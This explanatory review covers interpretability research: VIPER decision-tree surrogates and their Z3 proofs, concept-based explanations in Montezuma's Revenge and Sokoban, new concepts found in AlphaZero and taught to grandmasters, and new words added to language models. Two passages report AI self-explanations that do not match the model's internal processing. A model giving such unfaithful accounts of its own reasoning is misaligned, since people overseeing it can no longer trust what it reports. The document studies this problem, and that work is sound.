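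Later papers criticise the size of VIPER's trees. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that they do not achieve the best possible trade-off between size and performance. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a person can always trace the rules behind a large tree's action but cannot carry out the tree's computation. It also describes SCoBots, a 2024 system that uses ECLAIRE to turn a game-playing network into a set of rules.

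### What the proofs covered

VIPER is mainly meant for verification, which means proving that a policy behaves correctly in every situation of a given kind. In the simplified version of Pong, a wall replaces the opponent. The tree and the game's physics both consist of linear pieces, so a program called Z3 can determine whether the ball can ever get past the paddle by checking a large set of linear inequalities.

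The tree had played perfectly in tests, but Z3 found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle moves back and forth and may miss the ball. The network did not have this fault. Bastani and colleagues repaired the tree by adding a node at the top that selects a safer action there. Z3 then proved, in less than five seconds, that the repaired tree never loses from any starting position in the upper half of the screen, within a stated range of ball speeds. The proof applies only to the tree, so it is useful only if the tree plays instead of the network.

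The other proofs are narrower. Using a linear approximation of the physics, Z3 proved that the pole on the cart stays up for the first ten steps. For Atari Pong, the researchers had no mathematical description of the game, so they measured how far the tree's inputs can change before its action changes. This doesn't show whether the action is a good one. The measurement took under three seconds for each of five situations. For a network with the same inputs, a specialised tool took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes on four of the situations and was still running after an hour on the fifth.

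### Explanations in the user's vocabulary

The researchers supplied the terms in VIPER's trees. Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Gap*, let the user supply them. Their system explains, when asked, why the user's own plan would be worse than the agent's. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, for example, the agent might plan to jump over a skull, and the user might ask why it doesn't simply walk left. The system would answer that the agent can move left only if there is no skull on the left.

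The user first lists concepts that seem relevant, such as "on a ladder" or "skull on the left". The system trains a classifier for each concept to detect whether it is present in a given game state. When an action in the user's plan fails, the system lists every concept that was absent at that moment, including negated ones such as "no skull on the left". It then takes random walks from states in the two plans, looking for nearby states where the same action works. If moving left works somewhere without the key, having the key cannot be a requirement, so the system crosses it off. The remaining concepts are candidate explanations for why the action failed.

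When a plan works but costs too much, the system looks for the lowest cost it observes when certain concepts are present. For example, it might explain that attacking with a skull on the left costs at least 500, while the agent's whole plan costs 20.

A concept can also remain a candidate requirement by chance, particularly if it is nearly always present. If a concept is present in a share *p* of all states, each state where it is present and the action works multiplies the odds that it is a real requirement by 1/*p*. When *p* is one half, ten such states raise even odds to 1,024 to 1. When *p* is 0.9995, 500 such states raise them only to about 1.3 to 1. This calculation assumes that the classifiers make no mistakes, but the system allows for errors.

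Sreedharan and colleagues tested four failing plans in Montezuma's Revenge, using ten concepts that they supplied for each screen. They also tested versions of Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes a box to a target. In one version the player had to turn on a switch before pushing, and in others pushing was penalised ten times as heavily with the switch off or from certain cells. Thirteen students played the Sokoban games and supplied the concepts for them. The search found the right explanation every time. However, its confidence was barely above 50% for three of the four failures in Montezuma's Revenge, because conditions such as "no skull on the left" are true almost everywhere.

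These explanations describe the game more than any network. The researchers chose the plans by playing the games themselves, and the system learned the requirements and costs by trying actions in the games. The same method could describe a network's internal model of a game, but these tests do not show how well.

### The user study

Nineteen out of 20 students preferred an explanation of a failed plan that named the missing requirement to a shorter one that named only the action that failed. For explanations of costs, the paper says in one place that 16 out of 20 students preferred the concept-based version, and in another that 14 did. If 14 is right, the preference could be chance, since 20 coin tosses give at least 14 heads about 6% of the time.

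In another test, students played the Sokoban game with the switch and received an explanation whenever they tried a forbidden move.

| Explanation | Students | Average time | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing requirement | 23 | 44 seconds | 36 |
| Highlighted parts of the image | 25 | 134 seconds | 53 |

The highlighted regions always included the switch, but the students who saw them had to guess what it did, while the other group were told the rule. The comparison therefore shows that stating a rule helps more than pointing at part of a picture, but not that this method of finding rules is better than another.

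### When a concept is missing

If the search rules out every concept, the system reports that the vocabulary is insufficient instead of returning an unsupported explanation. It could then prompt the user for more concepts, perhaps highlighting the relevant part of the screen. Most methods for building surrogates give no such warning and return a tree or formula even when it fits badly.

The alarm can fail when the user has no concept for the real requirement but some other concept happens to be present in every sampled state where the action works. The system may then offer that concept as the explanation. A strict confidence threshold would remove many of these false explanations, but it would also have removed three of the four correct ones in Montezuma's Revenge.

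Sreedharan and colleagues prove that some set of concepts is always sufficient for a finite set of states and actions. Their proof gives every state its own concept, which turns the symbolic model into a list of states and outcomes. The guarantee is of little practical use because a person needs a small set of concepts that apply to many states.

### Symbols as a shared language

In *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm*, Kambhampati, Sreedharan and colleagues (2021) distinguish two reasons for giving AI systems symbols. They treat the first, that the systems might need symbols to reason well, as an open question. The second is that people need symbols to communicate. They argue that this alone is enough to require a symbolic interface, however the system works internally.

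One objection is that such an interface may misrepresent the system's reasoning. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave a clear description of how it adds, but the description did not match its internal method. The argument for a shared language explains why people need symbols, but it doesn't explain how to make them match the system's actual reasoning.

A second objection is that a system may rely on a concept that no user has, so the concept won't be on any user's list. Chess provides some evidence about how often this happens. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) reports that many human chess concepts can be read from the activations of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned by playing against itself, without any human games. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a transformer that plays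 at grandmaster level. They could read concepts such as control of the centre from its early layers with up to 85% accuracy, but from its deeper layers with only 50 to 65%. The drop shows that human concepts become harder to read in the deeper layers, but it doesn't show that the network has replaced them with better ones.

### Finding new concepts in AlphaZero

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack. AlphaZero combines a network, which suggests moves and evaluates positions, with a search through possible continuations. For a given position, the researchers took the continuation that the search rated best and compared it with worse ones. They then looked for a direction *v* in the network's activations that separates them:

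$$\min \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{subject to} \quad v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-} \ \text{ at every step } t$$

Here *z*⁺ and *z*⁻ are the activations along the better and worse continuations, and *v* must not be zero, which would satisfy the condition trivially. Minimising the absolute values of the entries of *v* favours directions that involve few neurons. If AlphaZero chose the better continuation because it avoids something, the inequality is reversed. A direction found this way represents whatever the chosen plan has more of than its alternatives, such as piece activity.

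To find advanced concepts, the researchers used positions where two AlphaZero versions of slightly different strength disagreed about the best move. Most of the resulting directions were still useless for teaching, so the researchers applied two filters.

The first filter tests whether a concept can be taught. For each direction, the researchers collected prototypes, positions where that direction separates the best continuation from a worse one. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in fewer than 20% of these positions, trained it on some of them and tested it on the rest. A concept passed only if the earlier version learned more from the prototypes than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts.

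The second filter tests novelty. The researchers found the main directions of variation in the network's activations on AlphaZero's games, *uᵃ*, and on grandmasters' games, *uʰ*. They then measured how well each set could reconstruct the concept:

$$\text{novelty} = \min_{\beta}\Big\lVert v - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \beta_i u_i^{h}\Big\rVert^2 - \min_{\gamma}\Big\lVert v - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \gamma_i u_i^{a}\Big\rVert^2$$

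A concept passed if the score was positive for every number of directions *k* tested. This filter removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so fewer than 2% of the original concepts survived both filters. Because the score only compares games, an idea that grandmasters understand but rarely get to play could also count as new.

### Four grandmasters

Four current or former world champions then tried to learn 13 of the concepts. Each player attempted four puzzles per concept, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then attempted new puzzles for the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

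| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose for eight concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain seven standard errors above zero. That standard error looks too small, because these changes are all in whole puzzles and add up to 11, so their standard error must be at least 0.3. The average gain is then less than three standard errors above zero, which is still some evidence of improvement, but much less than the published figure suggests.

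The cause of the improvement is less clear, because there was no control group. Grandmasters who had studied AlphaZero's solutions to random positions might have improved just as much by learning to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it is less likely with players of this level, who look for such moves anyway. Their experiment with the earlier version of AlphaZero did include training on random positions, so the evidence that the concepts themselves can be taught is stronger for the program than for people. The puzzles may also have differed in difficulty, although the researchers assigned them to the two tests at random.

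### Concepts taught by example

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, to provoke an enemy pawn into advancing, and planned to retreat it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakens the enemy king's defences, which makes it worthwhile for AlphaZero to sacrifice its queen several moves later. Provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens are both familiar to chess players, but the grandmaster found this combination unnatural. After studying the concept, the grandmaster scored two out of four on its puzzles, up from zero.

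Nobody wrote down a rule for this concept. Schut and colleagues roughly describe their concepts, calling another one "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board", but warn that any label oversimplifies. They gave the grandmasters positions and solutions without naming the concepts.

The score in this experiment measures fidelity, because it counts how often the grandmaster's move agrees with AlphaZero's. The grandmaster takes the place of the surrogate, and agreement on new puzzles rose from 25% to 47%. If the improvement was real, people can learn part of what a network does without a symbolic model, and the lack of a short rule is not evidence that a concept is beyond human understanding. But a person who has learned from examples can't give the result to someone else to check, as they could with a tree or a program. Nobody can tell whether the grandmaster learned AlphaZero's concept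 or a different one that often leads to the same moves.

However, learning by example is compatible with symbolic models. The system in the Sokoban study also learned its concepts from examples, such as "switch on" from states where the switch was on. Researchers could similarly name a direction in AlphaZero's activations and use it as a term in a rule. The rule would be short and exact, but readers would need to study positions to learn what that term means.

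### New words for machine concepts

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue for coining such words. They write that a familiar label encourages researchers to assume that a network's concept is the same as theirs. In 2017, for example, OpenAI found a neuron in a language model whose activation roughly followed whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". A new word would have reminded researchers that the network's concept probably differs from human ideas of sentiment in ways nobody has examined.

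They also answer the objection that existing words are enough because a long description can express any concept. They accept that this may be possible, but reply that people could hardly talk about houses if they had to describe one each time. A short word can also combine with others, as in "houseboat". This is a good argument that new words are convenient, but it leaves open whether any machine concept is impossible to describe without them. Another objection is that larger models will come to share human concepts anyway. They reply that systems with superhuman abilities will probably widen the gap between human and machine concepts.

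Their method adds one new word to a language model's vocabulary. Training adjusts only the list of numbers that represents this word at the input, so the model behaves exactly as before when the word is absent. The training data are pairs of better and worse responses to prompts that contain the word.

Two of their three experiments taught human concepts to Gemma, a language model from Google. One new word made it much more likely to write answers of a requested length, such as 600 to 1,000 words, which it never managed in the test without the word. Another made its answers more varied. When Gemma had to guess a number from 1 to 9, it nearly always said 5 or 7, so even 100 guesses had only about a 20% chance of including the right number. Adding the new word to the prompt raised that chance sharply.

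Only the third experiment tried to convey a concept from machine to human. Gemma rated its own answers, and the researchers trained a new word to mean whatever distinguished its highest-rated answers from its lowest-rated ones. Gemma wrote in rich, effusive language when asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely "good" in this sense. It refused to give a recipe when asked for one that was extremely "not good", apparently because its lowest ratings often went to refusals. The researchers had never trained Gemma on the negated phrase, so the new word could combine with ordinary language. But the difference in ratings was modest, with averages of 3.8 and 3.2 out of 5, and a person could describe both findings in existing words.

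In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) extended the method to concepts such as flattery and wrong answers, and asked models to explain the new words. One model defined the word for wrong answers as "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers". The researchers checked such descriptions by putting them into prompts and measuring whether they produced the same behaviour as the words.

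This check is much better than trusting the model's explanation without testing it, but it measures only how the description affects the model. Some descriptions contained what the researchers call machine-only synonyms, words that people see as unrelated but that have a similar effect on the model's behaviour. A description can therefore pass the check and still mislead human readers.
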